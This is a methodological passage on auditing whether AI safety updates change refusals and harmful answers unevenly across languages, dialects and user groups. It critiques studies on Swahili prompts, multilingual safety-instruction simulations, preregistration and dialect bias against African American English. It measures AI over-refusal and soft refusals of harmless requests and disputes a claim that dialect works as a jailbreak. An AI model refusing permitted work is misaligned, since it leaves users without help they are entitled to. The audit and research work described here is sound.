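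Native speakers found many mistakes in the machine-translated prompts, including an invented word for "Sikh". These mistakes might have prevented some refusals in Swahili, but it's hard to believe they prevented all 169. The Swahili prompts were also evidently clear enough for GPT-5.2 to complete the sentences, since the judge found stereotypes in 44.8% of its Swahili answers and 43.4% of its English ones. The researchers suggest that particular English words trigger the refusals, which fits the evidence, although they couldn't inspect the model.

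For sentences about race, the stereotype rate was 51.2% in Swahili and 39.2% in English. The English refusals may explain part of that difference, because a refusal contains no stereotype. The stereotype rates are also less certain than the refusal counts. In a separate check on social media posts, the same judge's accuracy at recognising signs of stress fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili, though faulty translations may account for some of the fall.

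### Translated or locally written prompts

Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. In the ten-language exercise, one English prompt was a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". Another prompt was a request for a way around the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the request was harmless. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to the annotators. But a faulty translation also produces a different answer, so that figure doesn't rule out translation errors.

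These errors usually distort static gaps more than uneven effects. Suppose translation makes a tenth of the harmful prompts in one language harmless, both versions of the model answer all of these, and the auditor wrongly counts those answers as harmful. True rates of harmful answers of 20% and 10% then appear as 28% and 19%. Each rate is 8 or 9 points too high, but the measured fall is 9 points instead of 10, because most of the error cancels.

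The alternative is to write prompts for each place. Of the 400 prompts in the Nigerian study, 228 were new and covered matters such as election rumours on WhatsApp and stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic groups. Translated American prompts would have missed much of this. In Pidgin, models gave harmful answers most often in the stereotypes category, at 44%. However, the researchers still wrote the new prompts in English first and then translated them. Azime and colleagues did the same with country-specific scenarios, which a language model drafted and local people checked.

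Prompts written separately in each language would be more natural, but they would make gaps between languages at a single point in time hard to interpret, because one language might have easier prompts. They are better suited to measuring an update, since each language is compared with itself on the same prompts before and after. Even so, an update that mainly affects questions about weapons will look uneven if one language's set contains more of them. A sensible audit would compare languages on a translated core set checked by native speakers, and separately report results on a locally written set that covers harms missing from the core set.

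## A preregistered experiment in sixteen languages

An auditor who chooses the languages, prompts, scoring or statistics after seeing the results can make an effect look uneven when it isn't. The usual safeguard is *preregistration*, which means publishing a time-stamped plan that fixes the hypotheses, data and analysis before anyone has seen the results. How well this works depends on what the plan contains and what the researcher already knew when filing it.

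*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) follows up four earlier experiments by Fukui, a psychiatrist who has worked with sex offenders. In those experiments, Fukui had language models play groups of ten people in up to sixteen languages and gave some of the characters a safety instruction in English. The instruction was in the *system prompt*, the text that a developer or company puts ahead of a conversation to steer the model. It didn't change the model's training, so the experiments can't show what safety fine-tuning does in any language, but their method makes them a good test case.

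### Ten characters under pressure

The first three experiments used one model, Llama 3.3 70B. In each run it played ten people confined to a residential facility for a week. Over 15 turns, the people in charge demanded sexual disclosures, then physical intimacy, then the punishment of anyone who resisted, and finally the expulsion of a member into the cold. The safety instruction told a character to refuse to take part in harm or coercion and to treat everyone with respect. This instruction was always in English, even when the characters spoke Japanese.

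Fukui scored every run with a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the run differs from the average. The first term is based on the share of utterances with text in brackets or between asterisks, which the characters used for inner thoughts. The other two come from keyword lists.

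Study 1 had 150 runs, 15 for each combination of language (English or Japanese) and share of instructed characters (0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%). In English the average index fell from 1.27 with no instructed characters to −1.22 when all ten had the instruction. In Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui reports these changes as Hedges' g, the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs, with a small correction for sample size. g was −1.84 in English (p < 0.001) and +0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.038).

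Those tests treat each language separately. An interaction test, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives a difference of 4.0 points between the two changes, with a standard error of 0.85 (z = 4.7). The instruction almost certainly worked differently in the two languages in these simulations, but it is much less certain that it did harm in Japanese. Study 3 repeated the two extreme conditions with 15 new runs of each. The English effect was again large (g = −2.72), but the Japanese effect shrank to +0.53, which could be due to chance.

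### What Fukui planned, and when

Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the summary, but calls Study 1 exploratory in the detailed account. A small pilot in Japanese had suggested four hypotheses, and Study 1 confirmed none of them. Nobody had predicted that the effect would reverse between languages. The p-value of 0.038 is therefore for a pattern noticed after the results were in, one of many that could have stood out. Finding a pattern this way is fine, but it needs to be tested on new data.

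Stage 1 of Study 2 compared groups with no instructed characters to groups with ten, in sixteen languages. Fukui then analysed the results, registered a plan, and 17 minutes later began Stage 2, which added groups with three, five and seven instructed characters. The two stages together produced 1,174 usable runs.

After Stage 1, the index was higher with the instruction in eight languages and lower in the other eight. The plan predicted that the instruction's effect would differ between these two sets, and Fukui reports that it did, with a p-value of 0.0003. But the test was circular, because the plan had defined the sets by the result it was going to test.

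The table shows each language's effect size as Fukui lists it, followed by two columns calculated from the published averages for each condition.

| Language | Effect as listed | Stage 1: 100% minus 0% | Stage 2: 70% minus 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Italian | +1.52 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| French | +1.23 | +0.44 | +0.01 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | +0.21 | +0.36 |
| Arabic | +0.69 | +0.12 | +1.09 |
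| Thai | +0.31 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Chinese | +0.28 | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Korean | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.20 |
| Portuguese | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Spanish | −0.39 | −1.04 | −0.88 |
| Polish | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| German | −0.58 | −0.35 | +0.23 |
| Swedish | −0.72 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | −1.64 | −0.27 | +0.52 |
| Russian | −1.83 | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| English | −2.49 | −1.03 | −0.10 |

### Effects on different scales

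The first two columns should be identical, because Fukui defines the listed effect as the average index at 100% minus the average at 0%, but they differ in every row. The English figure of −2.49 is the raw difference from Study 1 (−1.22 minus 1.27), while the Japanese figure of +0.77 is Study 1's Hedges' g. The raw Japanese difference in that study was 1.52. So at least two of the listed effects come from a different experiment and are on different scales from each other, and it isn't clear where some of the others come from.

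By the published averages, the index rose by only 0.19 in Dutch and 0.01 in Italian. This weakens Fukui's argument that collectivist cultures can't be the explanation, which relies on the worst reversals having occurred in Dutch, Italian and French. The signs still agree in all sixteen rows, so the eight-eight split holds after the correction.

The reported p-value of 0.0003 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 between runs in the same language and condition. With 15 runs per condition in each language, each figure in the third column then has a standard error of about 0.40 and a margin of error of about ±0.8. Only English and Spanish exceed that margin, and the index fell in both. Study 2 therefore does not clearly show that the instruction made things worse in any language, including Japanese.

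### Why the group test was circular

If the instruction had no effect in any language, about half of the sixteen differences would still fall above zero by chance, by 0.32 on average, and the rest about as far below it. Sorting the languages by sign would then produce two groups whose averages differ by 0.64, compared with the 0.72 observed in the experiment.

Fukui also reports that the groups were completely separated, with p below 0.001. This was guaranteed, because one group contained the positive values and the other the negative ones. The same test would give the same result for sixteen random numbers if eight were positive.

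A confirmatory test avoids this problem only if it excludes the data used to define the groups, and Fukui's test included them. The reported slopes, meaning the change in the index as the instructed share goes from 0% to 100%, are +0.20 for one group and −0.49 for the other. The published averages give these slopes when all five shares are used, including the 0% and 100% runs from Stage 1. Even if the instruction had no effect anywhere, a test built this way would be significant about nine times in ten.

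With the Stage 2 runs alone, the slopes are +0.27 and −0.25. The difference of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.5 (p ≈ 0.3). The index moved in the predicted direction in 12 of the 16 languages, compared with an average of eight expected by chance, so the split may reflect a real effect. But a sign test gives p = 0.08, and two of those 12 movements were only 0.01.

Stage 2 was also poorly designed for testing the split, because shares of 30% and 70% are too close together to show a slope clearly. Repeating the 0% and 100% conditions would have reduced the standard error from 0.5 to 0.2 with 480 new runs, a third fewer than the 720 Fukui planned for Stage 2.

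The registration did not prevent any of this, because the plan itself contained the circular definition. But its dates and wording let readers see that the groups came from Stage 1, which would have been much harder to discover if the paper had just presented two sets of languages.

### A threshold that was easy to pass

Another registered hypothesis was that the instruction's effect on a second index, of "dissociation", would correlate with *power distance*, a score for how far people in a country accept unequal power. Across the sixteen languages the correlation was 0.474, with a p-value of 0.064 and a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.79. Fukui counted the hypothesis as supported because the registered criterion was a correlation above 0.3.

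Fukui followed the plan and disclosed the p-value, but the threshold was lenient. With sixteen languages and no true correlation, chance would give a value above 0.3 about 13% of the time. A threshold set in advance controls false positives only if the researcher has worked out how often chance results would pass it. Fukui had also chosen power distance over another cultural score because it had done better in Stage 1, where the correlation was already 0.563.

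### What the indices measured

Preregistration can also commit a researcher to a poor measure. When Fukui analysed the components of the pathology index separately, the two sets of languages differed clearly only in private thoughts (p = 0.003). Sexual content changed by almost the same amount in both sets (p = 0.83), and the difference in protective speech could be due to chance (p = 0.14). So the languages where safety supposedly backfired were mainly ones in which characters wrote relatively more text in brackets or between asterisks. Fukui interprets this as withdrawal and inner conflict, but it could equally reflect a formatting habit or characters thinking harder about what to do.

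A worse problem is that obeying the instruction automatically raises the dissociation index. The index adds private thoughts and protective speech and subtracts sexual content, and the instruction told characters to protect others and avoid sexual content. The index rose in 15 of the 16 languages. Fukui describes this as a near-universal hidden cost of safety instructions, but much of the rise may only reflect characters following the instruction.

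### Other models

Study 4 repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, using ten runs per condition. In English the pathology index fell for both models, as it had for Llama, though the fall for Qwen could have been due to chance. In Japanese the index had risen for Llama (g = +0.77), but it did not rise for GPT-4o-mini (g = −0.50) or Qwen (g = −0.14).

Fukui concludes that the Japanese reversal is specific to Llama, but this again relies on comparing a significant result with two non-significant ones. Testing the differences directly gives p-values of about 0.03 for Llama against GPT-4o-mini and 0.12 for Llama against Qwen, and neither is significant after Holm's correction for two tests. The conclusion is plausible, but 40 Japanese runs of the two new models are too few to establish it.

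Fukui had also set a check that the instruction should increase protective language by at least a fifth. Both models passed this check in the pilot but failed it in both languages in the main experiment. Fukui reported the failure and kept the data. Fukui also reported a failed prediction in Study 3, where telling characters to address one another by name was expected to lower the pathology index in Japanese but raised it slightly. Without preregistration, a researcher could have left out the check or presented the rise as the expected result.

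The studies do not rule out the most basic alternative explanation for the Japanese result. The characters spoke Japanese but had their instruction in English, and that mismatch might have caused the result. Fukui acknowledges that none of the studies gave the same instruction in Japanese for comparison.

The later preregistered paper used over 600 simulations with four models to examine a related pattern, in which short ethical rules raised the dissociation index and rules with reasons raised it less. Fukui reports that the Japanese pattern "fully replicated" in Llama and appeared in none of the other three models. The Llama result is weak evidence because the hypotheses came from earlier Llama results in Japanese, and the test reused Llama runs from that earlier work. The other three models were tested with new runs, so the failure to find the pattern there is much better evidence.

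### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A time stamp on the plan can't prove that the researcher hadn't already seen the results, because anyone could run Llama 3.3 at any time. By contrast, a drug trial plan filed before the first patient enrols is convincing because the data don't exist yet.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that running another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting more human participants is slow and expensive. In a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The test had 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, system prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from a strong drift toward the number to a strong drift away from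 it. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing guarantee. The researcher works out the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside that model's developer can have tuned the prompts to it, because it wasn't available before registration.

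The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers varied the prompt wording and settings in 11 ways across 20 models from four developers. They counted a result as a "hack" when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

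On the next model, 17 of the 23 hacks for the reviews failed, as did 32 of the 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Seven of the configurations had produced a hack on the previous model, and six of those hacks failed on Grok. Genuine effects, which the researchers created by resampling the diaries, showed up about as reliably on the next model as in a second measurement with the same model.

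These figures probably reflect the effect of any fresh test more than the effect of switching models. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31% of trials, so many of the diary hacks may have been luck. The full results support this. Across all models and settings, 44 of 184 usable diary results crossed the 53% line, or 24%. After a hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases, or 27%. A hack on one model is therefore almost no help in predicting the result on the next. Repeating the test on new diaries with the same model might have given much of the same protection.

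Waiting for a new model without registering a plan offers little protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a determined researcher would try more. A researcher could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries limit this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period.

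The delay is short, with a median of about ten days in their data. Timing is even easier for safety audits, because the updated model doesn't exist yet. A developer can register the audit before training starts, and an outside auditor can do so before release. Both can test the prompts and scoring on the old version without learning anything about the update's effect.

### What an audit plan has to fix

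Vaccaro's template covers the exact model versions, the full prompts, the scoring, the treatment of unusable answers and the rule for interpreting the results. It also covers how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know, because the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth for producing the expected pattern. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) adds the unit of analysis, the correction for multiple tests, the rule for stopping data collection, and the range of models and dates that the conclusions will cover.

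The table applies these requirements to an audit of one safety update in ten languages.

| The plan fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | Nine named languages, each compared with English, with no merging or regrouping later |
| Outcomes and scale | Harmful compliance and over-refusal, in percentage points |
| Family of comparisons | All 18 interaction tests, with Holm's correction at 5% |
| Unit of analysis | Prompts, for claims about these languages; languages, for claims about languages in general |
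| Models | Exact identifiers of the old and new versions, access dates, system prompt and settings |
| Prompts | The final text in every language, filed with the plan |
| Scoring | The judge's version and instructions, and a random sample of answers for human labelling |
| Exclusions | One retry for an answer that the judge can't score, and a maximum failure rate per language |
| Sample size | A fixed number of prompts, with no additions after a look at the results |
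| Thresholds | The result that counts as harm, and the interval that would rule out harm that matters |
| Earlier knowledge | Every pilot run and every result already seen |

Several of these entries would have helped in the sixteen-language study. Grouping languages by something other than the outcome, such as language family, would have avoided the circular test. Stating the unit of analysis would have made clear that the 1,174 runs cover only sixteen languages, a small sample for a theory about culture.

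The exclusion rule deserves more care than it usually gets, because unusable answers are rarely spread evenly across languages. If a model writes garbled Telugu in 20% of its answers before an update and 5% afterwards, dropping those answers means the two versions are scored on different sets of prompts. Vaccaro lists four ways to handle refused answers (exclude them, fill in a value, retry, or count them as a separate category), and the choice can change the result substantially. Refusals are part of what a safety audit measures, so excluding them would make no sense there.

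### Room for discovery

One objection to a fixed plan is that it stops auditors from noticing what they didn't expect. An audit of harmful compliance in ten languages might miss that the model had started answering Swahili questions in English after an update, and an auditor who did notice would have to ignore it if they followed the plan strictly. The Japanese reversal was also a surprise, and no plan based on the pilot would have included it.

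A preregistered plan restricts only what the auditor may present as a test. Vaccaro has researchers declare which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and label them that way in the report. Auditors can still search the results in any way, as long as they treat what they find as a hypothesis until new data confirm it.

The second step can take little work. Suppose an audit makes 144 tests and finds five suspicious results. Under Holm's procedure, the smallest p-value in the original audit must be at most 0.00035 to count as significant. If the auditor writes new prompts for those five cases alone and registers the five tests, the threshold for the smallest p-value rises to 0.01. The prompts all need to be new, because running the five tests again on the old ones, or on a mixture of old and new, would repeat the mistake of the sixteen-language study.

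Waiting for the next model would be the wrong choice for such a follow-up, because that model will have had different safety training, and a clean result in Swahili wouldn't show that the earlier update had been harmless. To support a claim about one update, the auditor has to test the same two versions with fresh prompts and collect the answers before the developer withdraws the old version.

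## African American English: the same request in two dialects

Comparisons between languages depend on translation and on how well the model handles each language. Dialects of English share most of their words, so an auditor can change the dialect of a request and keep almost everything else the same. Most of the research is on African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers.

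### Refusals before and after fairness training

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports rare results for a dialect from before and after fine-tuning. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version written by crowd workers. They asked three models to rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. All three generally rated the AAE versions worse. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAE version of each tweet the scores it had given the standard one.

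Before this training, Llama often refused to rate the tweets, usually because of policies against profiling or judging people. That objection is reasonable, so fewer refusals aren't clearly an improvement here. When one prompt contained both versions of a tweet, Llama initially refused 11% of the time in both dialects. After the training, it refused 5.46% of the time in AAE and 2.85% in standard English. The uneven effect is (5.46 − 11) − (2.85 − 11), or +2.6 percentage points.

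But the 11% is probably the wrong starting point. A refusal of a joint prompt counts for both dialects, so those two rates had to be about equal. When Llama rated the tweets separately, it refused 42% of those in AAE and 39% of those in standard English. Kondapally and colleagues don't say which format the later figures come from, but the two dialects' rates differ in those figures, so separate prompts seem more likely. If so, the uneven effect is −0.4 points.

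The paper also omits the number of tweets behind the later figures. Its fine-tuning data had 1,721 pairs, including 173 kept for the final test. The two percentages match no whole number of tweets out of 173 or 2,019, but they match 94 and 49 out of 1,721. If 1,721 is the right total, most of the tweets compared came from the training data. The table gives the result for each possible total, treating the rates as independent.

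| Rates before training (AAE, standard) | Uneven effect (points) | Standard error with 173 pairs | Standard error with 1,721 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 39%, separate prompts | −0.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 11% and 11%, joint prompts | +2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect exceeds noise only in the bottom right corner, which assumes the less likely starting point. So in percentage points, there is no good evidence that the training affected the dialects unevenly. Ratios are less reassuring because, with separate prompts, Llama refused AAE tweets 1.1 times as often as standard ones before the training and 1.9 times as often afterwards. That change would be significant with 1,721 pairs but not with 173.

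Even a clear result would not show that the fairness part of the training caused it. Every training example ended in a list of scores, so the model was learning to give scores instead of refusing, regardless of their values. A control trained on the model's own unequal scores would separate the two effects. The results also come from one training run, and its effect on the ratings was mixed. When Llama rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects shrank for laziness and incoherence but grew for rudeness and aggression.

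### Refusals that don't look like refusals

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared two ways a model might learn who a user is. They gave Gemma-3-12B about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some conditions, the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, only the instruction was in dialect, and the AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". They also tested Qwen-3-VL-8B, which never refused.

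The researchers counted two kinds of refusal. In an *outright refusal*, the model says it can't or won't answer. In a *soft refusal*, it doesn't say no but still doesn't do the task. In its soft refusals, Gemma typically asked the user for the full prompt.

| Condition (2,201 prompts each) | Soft refusals | Outright refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| States being Black | 630 (28.6%) | 7 | 28.9% |
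| States being white | 440 (20.0%) | 15 | 20.7% |
| States being Singaporean | 408 (18.5%) | 6 | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 (5.3%) | 3 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in standard English | 95 (4.3%) | 5 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singlish (Singapore English) | 16 (0.7%) | 2 | 0.8% |

Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would have found 15 refusals for the white user and 7 for the Black user, and an auditor might have concluded that the model treated Black users slightly better. Haq and Saldías avoided this by adding phrases such as "please provide" to their search. The search caught 98.5% of refusals in a hand-checked sample, but a third of that sample was answers it had already flagged, a far larger share than in the full data. If we adjust for that, the search probably missed closer to a tenth of refusals.

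The comparison between the Black and white users is the best controlled, because their prompts differ in only one word. The jump from about 5% to about 20% is harder to interpret, because the stated identity also included a sex and a job, and no condition mentioned the job alone. Any part of the description might have caused the jump.

It is also debatable whether these are safety refusals. One of the prompts was "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asking for the rest of that sentence is a sensible reply. Haq and Saldías argue that genuine confusion would be equally common for every user. That is a good argument that the word "Black" changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a safety filter was involved.

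For AAE, the table doesn't support the paper's most striking conclusion, that writing in dialect works as a "jailbreak" which switches off refusals. The AAE instruction drew slightly more refusals than the standard English one, and fewer only than the prompts with a stated identity. The Singlish instruction did draw fewer refusals than the standard English one. None of the prompts was a harmful request, so the study can't show that dialect helps anyone obtain dangerous information.

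An auditor has to decide in advance what counts as a soft refusal, because researchers define the term differently. Yoon and colleagues had a model sort answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative suggestion without answering. A reply that asks the user for the full prompt fits none of these categories well. An update that replaced "I can't help with that" with polite requests for clarification would appear to reduce over-refusal under a narrow definition of refusal, even though users would get no more help.

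### Two findings from 2024 and what followed

The best-known study of the subject, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), adapted the *matched-guise test*, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and describe the speakers. The researchers gave models text in AAE or standard English, with no mention of race, and measured which traits the models associated with the writer. AAE drew more negative associations, even from models that described African Americans fairly positively when race was named. Training with human feedback had not removed this covert prejudice.

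Hofmann and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not isolate the effect of the training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B themselves with three methods of learning from human preferences, and measured its associations before and after. For each trait they averaged, over matched pairs of texts,

log(probability of the trait after the AAE text / probability after the standard text)

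The score is zero if dialect makes no difference. In Llama 3, very favourable and very unfavourable traits were both associated with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. One method raised the scores for personality traits by 0.175 on average, making the traits about 19% more likely after AAE text relative to standard text. But the rise was almost the same for every trait (standard deviation 0.031), so favourable and unfavourable traits kept their relative positions. Associations with explicit racial labels were easier to change.

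One possible reason is that the training signal is biased. Preference training often relies on a *reward model*, a program that scores answers as a human rater might. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found a bias against AAE in such models, so training on their scores could push a model toward standard English.

The other finding concerns national varieties of English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of a guessing game between real speakers from the United States, India and Nigeria. One player described a secret word, and the model had to name it from the conversation. The untrained Mistral model managed this about 8% of the time in every variety. Training on example conversations, the first stage of alignment, then raised its accuracy by these amounts:

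| Version trained from Mistral | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English | Uneven effect, US minus Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 | +15.2 | 14.1 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 | +20.3 | 16.0 |

Accuracy improved for speakers of every variety, but most for American speakers. Across the models in the study, the accuracy gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training, the later stage, changed accuracy far less.

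I would be cautious about blaming training for the whole gap. The speakers from each country had different conversations, and some may have been harder to follow. A model that fails 92% of the time does badly on both easy and hard transcripts, so a difference in difficulty would not show up until training made the model competent. Giving the model the same content in each variety would remove this problem.

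### One request, two dialects, two versions

A paired audit of an update puts each request to the old and new models in both dialects, which gives four answers. Each answer should come from a separate conversation. In Kondapally and colleagues' study, the gaps in DeepSeek-V3's ratings were on average 52% larger when the model was given both versions of a tweet together. Side-by-side results are relevant to a tool that ranks job applicants, but someone asking a chatbot for help sends only one version.

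The following invented example has 500 harmless requests.

| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in both dialects | 48 | 20 |
| Refused only in AAE | 12 | 30 |
| Refused only in standard English | 12 | 10 |
| Answered in both dialects | 428 | 440 |

The old model refused 12% of the requests in each dialect. The new one refuses 10% in AAE and 6% in standard English.

*McNemar's test* compares the dialects under one version of the model. It ignores requests with the same outcome in both dialects, since they carry no information about which dialect fares worse. If dialect made no difference, each of the remaining requests would be as likely to be refused only in AAE as only in standard English, like the toss of a coin. With b requests refused only in AAE and c only in standard English,

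z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the new model, z is (30 − 10) / √40, or 3.2, with a p-value of 0.002. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a z of only 2.3.

The formula is unreliable when b + c is small, and the appendix of *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* puts the limit at 20. Below that, an auditor can calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. The traditional exact test is too conservative, so *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts half the probability of the observed result. If 9 requests are refused only in AAE and 2 only in standard English, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

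Haq and Saldías don't report b and c, but their totals limit the possible values of z. Gemma refused 182 more prompts for the Black user than for the white one, so b − c is 182. Only 706 prompts had outcomes that differed across the six conditions, so b + c is at most 706 and z is at least 182 / √706, or 6.8. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain a gap that large. For AAE against standard English instructions, the difference is only 19 refusals and z could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.4, so b and c are needed to tell whether chance could explain it.

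McNemar's test can't show whether an update had an uneven effect. In the example it finds no difference for the old model and a significant one for the new, but comparing those two verdicts would repeat the mistake from the star-sign trial. Instead the auditor scores each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, and calculates for every request

d = (AAE new − AAE old) − (standard new − standard old)

| d | Requests | Typical case |
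|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | Newly refused in AAE and newly answered in standard English |
| +1 | 26 | Newly answered in standard English, still refused in AAE |
| 0 | 465 | No change, or the same change in both dialects |
| −1 | 8 | Newly answered in AAE, no change in standard English |

The uneven effect is the average of d, which is (2 + 26 − 8) / 500, or 4 percentage points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of requests, 0.273 / √500, or 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the update helped AAE speakers less.

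If the auditor had treated the four rates as independent, the standard error would have been 2.7 points and the interval would have run from −1.2 to 9.2. An unpaired audit would need almost five times as many requests for the same precision. Pairing improves precision because requests that the model refuses in both dialects, or stops refusing in both, no longer add noise.

### Paraphrases and repeated answers

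Paraphrases of one request, like translations of one question, carry less information than separate requests. If an auditor saves time by writing 100 requests and paraphrasing each one five ways, instead of writing 500, the ordinary standard error calculated from the 500 values of d will be too small.

A *clustered standard error* corrects for this by treating all answers to one request as a group. Miller gives the formula

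SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores from the same group. For d, each score s is the value from one paraphrase. If scores in a group tend to fall above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

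If each group contains m scores with a correlation of ρ between them, the squared standard error is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent scores. For five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 500 values give about as much information as 167 independent ones. An auditor who ignored the correlation would get false positives in about 26% of tests instead of 5%. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

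A simpler method is to average d over the paraphrases of each request and then apply the ordinary formula to the 100 averages. Another is to resample whole requests and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this for 30 questions with six paraphrases each and counts them as 30 independent units instead of 180.

Repeated answers to the same prompt should not be counted as independent either. Kondapally and colleagues ran every prompt five times, and Llama was more likely to refuse a tweet it had already refused. If their later rates came from the 173 test pairs, the 2.6-point gap between the dialects has a z-score of 1.2. Counting all five runs as independent would raise it to 2.7, which would look significant even though the extra runs add no new tweets.

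Collecting more answers to each question helps, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the squared standard error by a third. Unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds in total, because they can't remove the chance variation from which questions were chosen.

All 2,201 AAE prompts in Haq and Saldías's study used the same opening instruction. The study therefore measures the effect of that instruction precisely, but it has a sample of only one wording to support claims about AAE in general.

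### Does converted text represent real speakers?

A program or a language model can easily turn standard English prompts into AAE, but the result may not resemble how people write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two studies that found such synthetic text understates the effects of real dialect. If so, an audit based on synthetic text would be more likely to miss a problem than to report one that doesn't exist.

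In the paper's own approach, a Gemini model translated 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of them. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived. This figure measures their agreement, not the share of accurate translations. Six models then chose between a standard English and an AAE continuation of a text, and all six tended to choose the standard one even when the text was in AAE.

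When a model labels an AAE tweet negative and its standard English version neutral, it may be reacting to the dialect, or the translation may have changed the meaning. To check for translation errors, the researchers translated the standard versions back into AAE and calculated agreement only for tweets that kept their label after the round trip and whose back-translation sounded natural to the native speakers. For Gemma-3, agreement between the dialects was 84.9% over all tweets and 86.6% in this restricted set, so translation errors explain little of the disagreement. The restricted figure is uncertain by about 3 points, and leaving out unstable labels would raise agreement somewhat even if every translation were perfect.

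Grammatical features, especially multiple negation (as in "ain't nobody"), triggered the preference for standard English more strongly than other features did. Haq and Saldías's instruction signalled AAE mainly through spellings such as "wif" and the future marker "I'ma", and contained no multiple negation. They chose well-documented features to test how the model reacts to dialect cues, and they say the result is not natural speech. A model might respond differently to a fuller form of the dialect.

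Real tweets have drawbacks too. They are not requests to a chatbot, and the original collection inferred which accounts belonged to African Americans partly from their location. Many AAE speakers may also switch to standard English when they type a question to a chatbot, so a test in heavy dialect could overstate how often they encounter problems.

For a safety audit, I think the best compromise is to have AAE speakers rewrite the requests in their own words, as ReDial did with about 1,200 reasoning problems. Several writers should share the work so that the results don't depend on one person's style, and other speakers should check that the two requests in each pair mean the same thing. A smaller set of requests that AAE speakers write from scratch can supplement these pairs, as in an audit of languages.

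## Users who state their age, education or ethnicity: flagging many overlapping groups

Dialect gives a model only an indirect clue about a user, but users can also state their age, schooling, religion or ethnicity. Each user then belongs to several groups at once. A safety update could affect any of these groups or any combination of them, so an auditor has to make many more comparisons than with languages, and the comparisons overlap.

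### A survey that Llama sometimes refused to fill in

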